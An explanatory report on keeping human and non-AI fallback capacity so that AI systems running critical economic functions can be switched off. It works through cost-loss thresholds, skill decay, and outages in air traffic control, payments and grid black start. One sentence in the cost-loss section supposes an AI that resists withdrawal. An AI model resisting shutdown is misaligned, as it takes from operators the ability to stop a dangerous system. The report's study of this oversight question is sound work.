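# Human and non-AI fallback capacity for critical economic functions

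## What is fallback capacity, and why does switching AI off depend on it?

Fallback capacity is the people, equipment and procedures that can keep an essential function running, usually at reduced output, when the automation that normally runs it is gone. For example, an electricity company has some fallback capacity if its engineers can close circuit breakers by hand when the control-room software fails, and a bank has some if its staff can still approve payments from paper records. Degraded capacity is the share of normal output that a function delivers without its usual automation. Manual reversion is the switch from automated to human control.

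Engineers and emergency planners have dealt with the problem for decades. AI has widened it, because companies now give AI systems work that clerks, programmers and call-centre staff used to do, and someone may later have to remove one of those systems. The supplier may fail, an attacker may get into the system, or the system may start making dangerous mistakes that nobody can explain. Withdrawal of AI here means switching off, suspending or losing AI systems that do economic work, for any reason. AI is withdrawable if the function it serves can continue without it at a tolerable loss.

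Switching off an AI system is often technically simple. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a survey of the tools authorities would need to stop dangerous AI work, describes shutdown as "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the systems have not spread beyond data centres. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also accept that disconnecting a known machine works in many settings, but they worry about dependence. An organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find that it can't do without it, because it has nothing else to run the service on. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures make stopping less disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors, including independent fallback, but they don't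 specify its form or give numbers, so it works as a checklist but can't be used to work out how much fallback is enough.

### People, equipment, procedures

People count towards fallback capacity only if they can do the work now, without the AI. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study staff who check work alongside an automated checker. They point out that having reviewers in a process diagram, or getting good results with the checker running, is no evidence that the reviewers would catch an error without it.

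Equipment counts as fallback capacity if it runs without the AI and without the networks that the AI came through. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, a programme that prepares infrastructure operators for attacks by hostile states. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported that CISA wants operators to be able to keep services running while their operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment) is cut off from business and supplier networks. CISA also wants them to document their systems, back up critical files and practise switching to manual operation. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and US and other allied agencies, recommends human oversight of AI in these systems and its inclusion in incident response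 plans.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an AI system's scores and classifications stay in an organisation's records after the system is withdrawn, and that staff go on treating them as fact. If the AI was withdrawn because it was wrong, the people who take over may start from its mistakes.

A gap in any of the three parts limits the other two. A skilled dispatcher with no working telephone and no current map of the network can do very little. Plans on paper tend to hide such gaps. Writing about British financial firms, Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback which a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby holds that it protects them only if the human path has staff who can still work without the AI and who exercise it often enough to keep it usable. A firm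 that has let the old manual process lapse has no real fallback, even if its risk register lists one.

### Four things to fall back on

Most plans name people as the fallback. One of Shelby's examples is a financial firm whose AI assistant answers first-line customer queries. The firm can carry on without the assistant as long as its contact centre is large enough to take all the calls. But each cut to the contact centre looks sensible while the assistant works, and at some point the remaining staff can no longer handle all the calls.

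Simpler automated systems can take over some tasks. Another of Shelby's examples is a firm that replaces a rules engine, a program that flags payments when they meet fixed conditions, with a machine-learning model. If the firm keeps the old rules up to date, it can return to them, presumably with worse detection, since firms usually replace them to improve detection. If it has scrapped them and has no other non-AI path, it can't monitor payments without the model. A rules engine's great advantage over people is that it does not get out of practice, but few of the jobs that firms now give to language models were ever done by one.

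Switching to another AI supplier keeps output closest to normal. Shelby recommends that firms put a common interface between their applications and the underlying model so that they can replace one provider with another. This raises substitutability, the ease and speed with which a firm can replace a lost component. Switching suppliers works well after a bankruptcy or an outage, but poorly when several suppliers' models share a flaw or a government order covers them all. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that fallback has to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is there for, and that additional copies of a hazardous system can make the hazard harder to interrupt.

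The last option is a safe stop, in which operators halt the function in a harmless state and do without it for a while. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, treats this as the obvious choice wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air cannot simply stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Where a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment required. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Gan and Gan reach a similar conclusion about office work: an organisation that can safely delay a decision or suspend a service may need few human experts in reserve, or none. This could apply to a software company that can postpone a release for a week, but not to a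 water utility, which has to maintain its supply.

Shelby's scheme sorts a firm's uses of AI by what happens when the AI becomes unavailable. A use is substitutable if another model or provider can take over, degradable if a manual process or rules engine can keep the service running at a reduced level, and irreducible if there is no fallback. The scheme has no category for uses that can safely stop, because it covers services that regulators require firms to keep running.

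### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge's paper is mainly about the first kind of fallback and treats the safe stop as a side matter. Most later work on the subject starts from its main argument. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But the operator no longer does the daily work that taught the skills needed to take over.

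Bainbridge describes three things operators lose when a plant is automated. The first is skill in manual control. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while under an inexperienced one the output swings back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may now be an inexperienced one. The second is knowledge of the plant, because people recall best what they use often and develop this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The third is awareness of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. Yet an emergency demands more skill than an ordinary day, because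 something is already wrong.

The operator also cannot rely on watching more closely, because in vigilance experiments even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Operators who have learned the plant through computer displays may also lose those displays in an emergency, when they need them.

Two further observations matter for AI. In 1983, the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators, who had skills that the next generation would not have. The early years of automation therefore make the fallback look better than it will be later. The systems that fail least may also need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

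*Ironies of Automation* argues from industrial experience and a few laboratory studies. It does not estimate how fast skills fade, though later researchers have measured this. People can also resist the loss of skill it describes. Bainbridge suggests a short spell of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on simulators, but warns that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Gan and Gan add that an organisation can preserve a skill without preserving every old task, provided it checks whether the substitute exercises work.

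Firms may not pay for the exercises. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that can keep workers engaged in a task by giving up some current output. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm expects to need the workers less often and stops keeping them engaged. Gan and Gan get a comparable result for checking, in a simulation with invented parameters. With a weak automated checker, staff and checker together catch 86.8% of errors, and staff alone catch 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a strong checker, they catch 99.3% together, but staff alone catch only 21.5%, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. In both models, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it.

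Retraining that starts after the failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. In Gan and Gan's example, again with hypothetical figures, an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets nothing from new training until the fourth period after the failure. It must therefore start with a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to stay at or above 1 until the training takes effect.

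Bainbridge's irony is worse when people never had the skills in the first place. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and notes that people who use agents from the start may never learn the basic skills of the work. A refresher course would not be enough for them, because it assumes they once had those skills.

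### When is withdrawal worth its cost?

Suppose the people in charge of an AI system have some evidence that it is dangerous. Let p be the probability that serious harm follows if they let it continue, L the size of the loss, and C the cost of withdrawing it. The expected loss from continuing is p × L, while the cost C of withdrawing is certain. They should withdraw the system when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

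Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922 and illustrates it with ice on the road, where someone can pay for protection in advance or risk the damage. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss, so a forecast user should take them whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

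Suppose, with invented figures, that a function relying on AI produces output worth 10 units a day, the possible loss is 1,000 units, and the AI is withdrawn for five days. With no fallback, the function stops and 50 units are lost. With a fallback that delivers 90% of normal output, 5 units are lost.

| | No fallback | Fallback at 90% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of withdrawal, C | 50 | 5 |
| Withdraw if p exceeds | 5% | 0.5% |
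| Decision at p = 0.1% | continue | continue |
| Decision at p = 2% | continue | withdraw |
| Decision at p = 20% | withdraw | withdraw |

Fallback changes the decision only when the probability that a warning is real lies between 0.5% and 5%. Early evidence about a misbehaving system, such as an odd log entry or a failed test that engineers cannot reproduce, may well fall in that range. If fifty warnings each have a 2% chance of being real, one on average will be. Withdrawing the AI all fifty times saves 1,000 on average, and costs 2,500 without fallback or 250 with it. Fallback lowers C, which justifies withdrawing the AI on weaker evidence, even though most of those withdrawals will turn out to be unnecessary.

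The rule depends on assumptions that weather forecasters can make more safely than AI operators can. One is that withdrawal prevents the whole loss. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that stopping a system does not undo what people and other software have already done with its output. If withdrawal prevents only half the loss, both thresholds double, to 10% and 1%. An AI that resisted withdrawal would weaken the rule further. Forecasters also have long records from which to estimate p, and they make the same decision many times. For a new kind of AI failure, the estimate of p may be little better than a guess, and a large enough L can justify switching off on almost any suspicion, which gives an operator no usable guidance.

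This also assumes that whoever pays C bears L. A firm that would bear only 30% of the damage would wait to switch AI off until p passed about 17% without fallback, or 1.7% with it. It would also have less reason to keep a fallback. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm maintains less staff skill than one that bears all of it, so its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50%.

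Fallback capacity also can't reduce every part of C. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a systems-engineering method of accident analysis to AI, describes controllers who see that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. Some depend on the system for revenue or to run a service, and a fallback helps them directly. Others have powerful backers who want the system to continue, or have staked their own reputations on it. Spare staff and manual procedures do little to reduce those pressures.

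### Why the available cases are imperfect

Hardly any large organisation has yet had to operate without AI that had replaced most of its workers. The evidence in the following sections therefore comes mainly from older automation: power grids that restart after a total blackout, nuclear operators who must keep requalifying, airline pilots who practise flying by hand, and companies that went back to pen and paper after cyberattacks. These cases show what working fallback requires, and several are well documented.

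These cases probably look too encouraging as a guide to AI labour, because the automation in them is narrow and the employer still has the people. An autopilot flies the aircraft, but two pilots are in the cockpit. A manufacturer that loses its ordering system to hackers still has warehouse staff who know where the stock is. If AI takes over a whole occupation, its former workers will have retired or moved to other jobs, and no juniors will be training to replace them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms which hollow out their human base may preserve throughput while losing the capacity to recover. Frimpong's *AI Debris* likewise argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the human ability it displaced, though neither of its two cases documents such a loss. Amazon abandoned a biased hiring tool, but no independent account exists of what its recruiters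 could do afterwards. The extensive public record of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal covers debt, broken families and the fall of the cabinet, but contains little about officials' skills.

The other difference is scale. A company hit by hackers can often hire consultants, borrow equipment or send customers to a competitor whose systems still work. Shelby notes that many financial firms rely on the same few AI providers, so a fault in one widely used model would reach all of them at once.

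## Which economic functions need a fallback, and how much must it deliver?

No country can keep trained staff on standby for every job it hands to AI, and most jobs don't need them. If a program that writes product descriptions goes down for a week, the shop can reuse last week's descriptions. Four tests help identify the functions that need a fallback: how long people can go without the function before serious harm begins, how quickly someone can repair or replace what has failed, how many other functions depend on it, and whether operators can stop it safely.

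Whether a function needs a fallback depends on the time until its loss causes serious harm (H) and the time needed for repair or replacement (R). If R is longer than H, a fallback has to cover the period between them; otherwise the operator can wait for the repair. Stocks lengthen H. A town with a full water tower can do without its pumps for some hours, whereas a grid stores little electricity and can fail within seconds. R depends on why the system is unavailable. Restarting a crashed program may take minutes, but an operator who has switched off an AI system because it is dangerous can't simply restart it, so R becomes the time needed to find another way of doing the work.

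Electricity is the function that others depend on most, because pumps, phones, card terminals and hospitals all need it. Dependence also lengthens R. If a power company's control room needs the phone network and the phone masts need power, each can delay the other's repair.

Operators can usually refuse new work more safely than they can drop work already under way. A hospital can postpone hip replacements, but surgeons can't leave a patient in the middle of an operation.

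The table applies the tests to seven functions. The times are rough judgements. The last column gives a published minimum or target for some functions and lists what the level depends on for the others. The water and food figures come from the *Sphere Handbook* (2018), whose minimum standards aid agencies use in disasters. The electricity figure is Great Britain's standard for restarting the grid after a total blackout. The payments figure is the limit that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee applies to critical payments.

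| Function | Time until serious harm | Quick to replace? | Who depends on it | Safe to stop? | Level the fallback must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Minutes to hours | No | Almost everyone | No | 60% of regional demand within 24 hours |
| Water | Hours to days | Partly, by tanker | Homes, hospitals, industry | No | 15 litres per person per day |
| Payments | Hours to days | Partly, by cash | All trade | Briefly | Critical payments by the end of the day they fall due |
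| Food | Days in shops, months on farms | Slowly | Everyone | No | 2,100 kilocalories per person per day |
| Hospital care | Minutes for emergencies | Partly, by other hospitals | Patients | Only planned care | Emergencies first, the rest by local decision |
| Air traffic control | Minutes for aircraft in flight | No | Airlines, freight, travellers | Only departures | 80% by hand judged unjustified in the UK |
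| Software maintenance | Hours for a flaw under attack, otherwise weeks | Partly | Every function that runs on software | Mostly | Set by the service that the software runs |

A percentage of normal output is a poor target for some of these functions. People in England each use roughly 140 litres of water a day at home, but about a tenth of that, 15 litres, is enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing. For software maintenance, a small team that can fix urgent faults may be enough, because most updates can wait. But the team has to know the code, which is hard if an AI system wrote most of it.

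### How officials choose functions and set levels

In 2019 the US agency CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, activities so vital that their disruption would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety. It sorted them into four groups: connect, distribute, manage and supply. They include generating electricity, supplying water, providing medical care, and payment, clearing and settlement services. CISA listed functions instead of companies or buildings so that analysts could trace how a failure in one industry spreads to others. The list helps with the test of dependence, but it contains no minimum output for any function.

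Since March 2022, UK financial regulators have required banks, insurers and other large financial firms to identify their "important business services", those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the stability of the firm or the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption it may allow. It maps the people, technology and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since March 2025, firms have had to show that they can. Firms must assume that the disruption has already happened, whatever the cause, so they can't avoid the exercise by arguing that their systems are reliable. A separate regime for critical suppliers, in force since January 2025, could also cover AI companies.

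Impact tolerances always include a length of time, and a manager who has to hire fallback staff needs a share of output. With some simplification, one follows from the other. Suppose payments arrive at a steady rate, the automated system is out for R days, and staff work through the queue in order, handling a share s of the normal volume by hand. After R days they have dealt with the payments that arrived in the first s × R days. The oldest payment still waiting is therefore R − sR, or R(1 − s), days old. If no payment may be more than D days late, then R(1 − s) must not exceed D, which gives

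s ≥ 1 − D/R.

If a firm can tolerate a delay of two days, its staff must handle at least 60% of the normal volume during a five-day outage and 80% during a ten-day outage. A firm that plans for a short outage will therefore keep too few people for a long one. It can lower the required percentage by handling urgent payments first and letting the others wait longer. These percentages assume that the repaired system clears the backlog quickly.

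CI Fortify, CISA's programme for infrastructure operators, began in Australia and plans for outages of weeks to months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) recommends that operators be able to isolate vital operational technology from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services going. It defines critical services as those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and economic stability. Operators also need to be able to rebuild the isolated systems completely from tested offline backups. The Directorate warns that isolation "will break businesses processes", and that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated work that crossed between the isolated network and other networks. It lists staffing levels among the reasons an operator may struggle to isolate completely.

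CISA launched the US version on 5 May 2026, according to WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026). Operators should plan for a crisis in which they can't trust their phone lines, internet connections or suppliers, and attackers already have a foothold in the operational network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA asks them to name their critical customers, such as military bases and other essential services, and to set targets for the service those customers will get. The law firm Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* treats the target as the minimum acceptable level in an emergency. It also advises operators to look for recovery steps that rely on a supplier's licensing server, because they may not be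 able to reach it.

On 28 July 2026 the two countries and their partners published a guide to isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets out six steps:

1. Identify vital systems and networks.
2. Identify critical customers.
3. Group networks and machines by how critical and how trusted they are.
4. Map the connections to vital systems and find the points where staff could cut them.
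5. Build effective separation and isolation points.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

Building the isolation points takes the most preparation, because staff can physically disconnect a system in a crisis only if engineers have already separated it from everything else. CISA (2026) says the guide also includes temporary measures for organisations that can't isolate systems physically, but calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution.

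An operator that follows this advice will also lose access to any AI model it reaches over the internet. Isolation drills are therefore a practical test of whether a utility can run without outside AI, although officials designed them to prepare for hackers. CISA lets operators decide what level of service to maintain, just as UK regulators let firms set their own tolerances. This is sensible to the extent that operators know their own systems, but an organisation that bears only part of the harm from a disruption may set the level too low.

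### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the computer that processes flight plans for UK airspace received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control there, uses this system to pick out the UK part of each route and pass it to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reports that the software, looking for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, accepted the code DVL, for Deauville in France. DVL is also the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which was the point in the airline's plan. The resulting route left the UK before entering it, so the software shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut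 down, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

Staff then began to type in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the automatic system handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak. At 800 plans an hour, manual entry could cover about 7.5% of the load. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan. According to NATS's own investigation, flight-plan processing was mostly manual in the late 1990s and had been largely automatic since 2004. By 2023 the remaining manual capacity was only enough for routine corrections.

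Controllers had some time because their system stored four hours of flight data. But the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, route or height, and staff spent most of their manual capacity updating flights already in the air. NATS judged that after about two hours staff would be unable to keep up with the changes, however much data the system had stored, so it had to restrict departures well before the four hours were up. It limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The last limit was half the nominal manual rate because the entry staff were also making these updates. The limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so long-haul flights kept arriving as well.

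Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restriction ended at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. According to NATS, about 75% of the day's planned flights operated, even though the fallback's hourly capacity was below 10%. Stored data had supported the morning's traffic, and long-haul flights were exempt. Still, the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

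NATS told the reviewers that it did not keep a larger manual capacity because handling 80% of normal volume by hand would take about 200 more staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the seven busiest months, and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected so much hurried typing to cause more errors and an unacceptable safety risk. The reviewers accepted that a fallback on that scale was not justified on safety or cost grounds, but recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements.

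The costs and benefits are closer than that conclusion suggests. The system had run for nearly five years before this failure, and one failure in five years at £75 million to £100 million averages £15 million to £20 million a year, which is more than the extra staff would cost. But one failure is a poor guide to how often such failures happen, NATS has since fixed the fault, and an 80% service would still have left some flights delayed. In addition, NATS would pay for the staff, while airlines and passengers would get most of the benefit.

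A quicker repair might have achieved more for less. NATS did not speak to the software's manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. The system restarted about an hour and fifty minutes after that first call. If NATS had called at 09:00 and the work had taken as long, the system would have been back shortly before the first restrictions began. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the manufacturer said that earlier work by NATS engineers had helped it rule out several causes. The engineer who could restart the hardware was also on call at home and needed an hour and a half to arrive. Keeping engineers of that grade on site at all times would have taken 102 more people and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this was too much for the whole year but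 saw a case for it in summer.

### How many people does a fallback need?

NATS's estimate can be checked with a simple formula that applies to any work that arrives as separate cases:

people at work = cases per hour × share to be kept × hours per case by hand.

Multiplying the number of cases to be handled in an hour by the hours each one takes gives the hours of labour needed in that hour. One person supplies one hour of labour per hour, so the result is also the number of people needed.

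At Swanwick, seven terminals produced about 60 plans an hour. If one person worked at each terminal without a break, a plan took 7/60 of an hour, or seven minutes. Handling 80% of 800 plans an hour would then need about 75 people typing at once (800 × 0.8 × 7/60), which means 68 more people and 68 more terminals.

Covering every busy hour takes more people than one shift. If the extra 68 are needed for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and each works 36 hours a week, the roster needs 68 × 16 × 7 / 36, or about 212 people, close to NATS's figure of 200. The 16 and 36 hours are assumptions, so the match shows only that the estimate is reasonable in size.

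Planners can usually save the most by reducing the share of normal output that a fallback must deliver. Suppose an insurer's AI system settles 400 claims an hour, each of which would take a trained clerk half an hour. Replacing all of its work would require 200 clerks on duty. If only a tenth of the claims are urgent, 20 clerks are enough, provided that someone can quickly identify the urgent ones. If the AI also did the sorting, the clerks would have to read every claim to find them.

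The formula gives a minimum. It assumes that cases arrive evenly, so a team that can only just keep up with the average will fall behind in every busy period. The number of cases may also rise in a crisis. The UK reviewers noted that airlines file more flight plan changes during disruption because they are looking for ways around it. The formula also uses the time people need per case today. If staff have not done the work for two years and take twice as long over each case, the firm needs twice as many of them.

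### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the network that carries radio and radar signals for US air traffic control became unstable. Extra clerical staff could not have helped, and the fallback was to halt departures nationwide. The FAA, which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, said that it did so out of caution after a technical problem began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that the instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports. Traffic resumed at 8:15 pm, about four and three-quarter hours after the trouble began. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) put the resulting cancellations at more than 18,000,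 which may include later days.

The halt was safe for passengers at the gate, but about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, according to AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage*. Controllers could still track and talk to them because some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working. Life-saving, police and military flights also continued. The halt therefore relied on enough remaining capacity to land the airborne traffic. If the whole network had failed at once, the FAA could still have halted departures, but controllers would have had far fewer ways to guide the airborne aircraft.

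Officials agree that the failure began while L3Harris, the contractor that owns the network, was replacing an old router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper to fibre lines, but they disagree about who caused it. The FAA says the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed the older equipment. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reported that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change to fibre. But The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and the maker of the older routers both say the two types can work together if engineers set them up properly. FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House hearing in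 December that the main fibre line at the site had a fault unknown to the installer. Investigators had found no sign of a cyberattack by mid-November, and the inspector general is investigating.

The case also shows how different R can be for the same function. L3Harris steadied the network within hours by blocking two sites, but the Wall Street Journal reported that an alternative to its network may not be available for several years. Duffy complained that he could not cancel a network that the company owns and the FAA operates on. A five-hour stop is a workable fallback for a faulty router, but not for a supplier that the government no longer trusts. An AI supplier that had become unsafe would pose the same problem as one the government no longer trusts.

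### Food and payments

Society cannot suspend food production, but researchers have estimated how much would remain without modern industry. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled a worldwide infrastructure collapse that ends the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. They fitted a statistical model relating present-day yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat around the world to the inputs farmers use, then reduced those inputs. In the first year, while farmers ration the remaining stocks, yields fall to 15% to 37% below present levels, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, yields are 35% to 48% below present levels. In the terms used here, farming without industrial inputs has a degraded capacity of 52% to 65%.

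Those are world averages. The losses are much worse in places that use the most fertiliser and machinery, reaching about 75% in parts of Europe and the Americas, while most African countries lose less. People eat only part of the harvest, since much of it goes to animal feed and some to fuel. A country could protect its food supply by diverting those crops to people, but only if it can still harvest and transport them. The study covers the loss of the inputs themselves, a far harsher event than the loss of AI. If a fertiliser plant lost its AI control system but its operators could still run it by hand, farmers would notice little.

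*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a still worse case, in which all farming ends. Its main example of food made without farms is protein from bacteria that feed on methane. It finds that the US already produces enough of the major inputs, such as natural gas, to make the calories its population needs. The country would still have to build the factories. Its food reserves would give it more time to do so than most countries have, an example of a stock making H long enough for a slow replacement.

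Payments have much shorter deadlines, and Sweden has gone further than most countries in giving up cash, the old fallback. Surveys by the Riksbank, its central bank, suggest that Swedes use cash for roughly one in ten purchases in shops. If card payments failed nationwide, cash could not easily take over the other nine. Shops would need change and staff who are used to handling cash, some no longer accept it, and cash machines need the same kind of network connections as cards. For the first day or so, people would have only the notes already in their wallets.

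The Riksbank has therefore worked with banks, card companies and retailers on card payments that work offline. Normally the customer's bank approves each purchase through the shop's terminal. In offline mode the terminal accepts the card and PIN, stores the purchase, and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. The bank can't check the balance before the sale, so someone has to bear the risk that the customer has no money. The plan covers essential goods such as food, medicine and fuel for interruptions of up to seven days, and the Riksbank set 1 July 2026 as the target date. Offline cards keep far more trade going than cash could, but they still need a working terminal, so in a long power cut shops without their own electricity would have to rely on cash.

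## How does a power grid restart after a total blackout, and what does that ability cost?

Shops without their own electricity can fully reopen only when the grid comes back, and a grid that has gone completely dark is hard to restart. A large power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and it normally takes that electricity from the grid. After a total blackout, most stations therefore can't start until another one has. In a black start, engineers restart generators, and then the grid, with no electricity from outside. Grid operators choose the first generators years in advance, pay to keep them ready and test them, so black start is one of the few fallbacks with a known price and a record of how well it works.

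### From one generator to a whole grid

A restart begins with a black-start unit, according to ERCOT's *Black Start Procedure* (2025), an overview from the company that runs most of the Texas grid. This is typically a generator that a smaller one, such as a diesel engine, can start. Most black-start units run on gas or water power, according to Austin Energy's *Black Start* (2024), a fact sheet from the city's electricity company.

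Operators isolate a transmission line from the rest of the dead network and use it to carry power from the black-start unit to a nearby station, the next-start unit. Engineers call this route the cranking path. The next-start unit uses the power to run its pumps and fans. Once it is generating too, the two stations can energise more lines, start other stations and supply a few customers. Together they form an island, a small grid that runs on its own. Operators build several islands at once in different parts of the state.

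Few people get their power back at this stage. A generator needs some demand to run steadily, so operators connect just enough customers to balance its output, and they do it in small blocks. The reason is the energy stored in the generator's spinning rotor. When customers draw more power than the turbine is supplying, the difference comes out of the rotor, which slows down, and the grid's frequency falls with it. If E is the stored energy at the normal frequency f, and customers suddenly draw ΔP more than the turbine supplies, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

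f × ΔP / (2E).

Operators restarting a grid reconnect customers in small blocks, because a lone generator has little stored energy to steady its frequency. For example, a 100 MW generator running at the American frequency of 60 Hz might store 400 megawatt-seconds in its spinning rotor. If operators connect 5 MW of customers, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.4 Hz a second. If they connect 20 MW, it starts to fall by 1.5 Hz a second. Texas relays start to cut customers off automatically at 59.3 Hz. The 20 MW block would bring the frequency down to that level in about half a second, probably before the turbine could respond, while the 5 MW block would take nearly two seconds. The complete Texas grid stores several hundred times as much energy, so either block would barely change its frequency.

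Operators also choose one unit in each island to hold the frequency constant, a setting called isochronous mode. The other units share the load by adjusting their output as the frequency moves. If two units were both set to hold the frequency constant, each would keep correcting for the other. Operators have to control voltage too, because it rises on long lines with little demand. Reconnecting homes that have been without power for hours makes it harder to balance supply and demand, since their heaters and refrigerators all switch on together and draw more power than usual.

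Before joining two islands, operators match their frequencies and voltages and wait until their alternating currents are in step. If operators close the switch between them at the wrong moment, a surge can shut both islands down. The joined islands then grow until they cover the whole grid.

ERCOT says restarting the Texas grid after a total blackout could take several days to weeks, while Austin Energy reports that experts expect weeks to months. Texas has never had to do this, so nobody can be sure how long it would take.

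### People direct the restart

Normally, ERCOT's market software sends power stations output targets every five minutes. After a blackout, the market stops, and it reopens only as the last step of the restoration. Until then, people run the entire grid manually, following written plans and talking to each other.

ERCOT's *Black Start Services Request for Proposal* (2025), which sets the terms for companies offering the service, requires a black-start plant to begin its start-up procedure immediately and try to reach its local transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines in its area. The plant may not connect to the grid until that company or ERCOT tells it to. Staff at one plant can't see whether a line is damaged or what is happening on a neighbouring island. ERCOT intends the plan to work even if some black-start units fail, but someone would then have to decide which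 plant takes over. If remote controls also fail, crews can close breakers by hand at the substations, as Ukrainian utilities did after hackers cut power in 2015.

Some of this work is unfamiliar to the people who would have to do it. For *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), staff of the federal energy regulator (FERC) and of the body that sets US grid reliability standards (NERC) questioned nine electricity and gas companies. One transmission company said that some plants rarely use isochronous mode and that it had had difficulties with them. It also said that nobody had a verified list of the plants that could use this mode, which ERCOT would need if one of its contracted units failed.

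NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the work to the other two grids of the mainland US. Most companies involved in restoration said they train on simulators, and plants usually train for black starts once a year. NERC saw no sign that the simulations included extreme cold, although the two major US winter storms of the preceding years had both knocked out black-start units.

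Restarting a grid depends on working telephones and substation batteries. ERCOT requires each black-start plant to have a voice link to its transmission operator that works for 72 hours without grid power, and it requires similar links among the transmission operators and between them and ERCOT. Arrangements elsewhere are weaker. In NERC's survey, plants and their fuel suppliers communicated mostly by landline and email, and only one plant had a satellite link to its main fuel supplier. The batteries that run substation controls last between 4 and 70 hours, and most are designed to last eight. Some companies have portable generators to recharge them, but crews would have to take these to many sites at once.

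### How Texas buys and tests the service

ERCOT invites power companies to bid every three years. It used to do so every two years, but companies asked for more certainty. For the 2027 to 2029 contracts, ERCOT published its terms in November 2025, with bids due in February 2026. Each bidder names an hourly price for standing ready and a separate price for keeping backup fuel, and ERCOT pays the winners what they bid.

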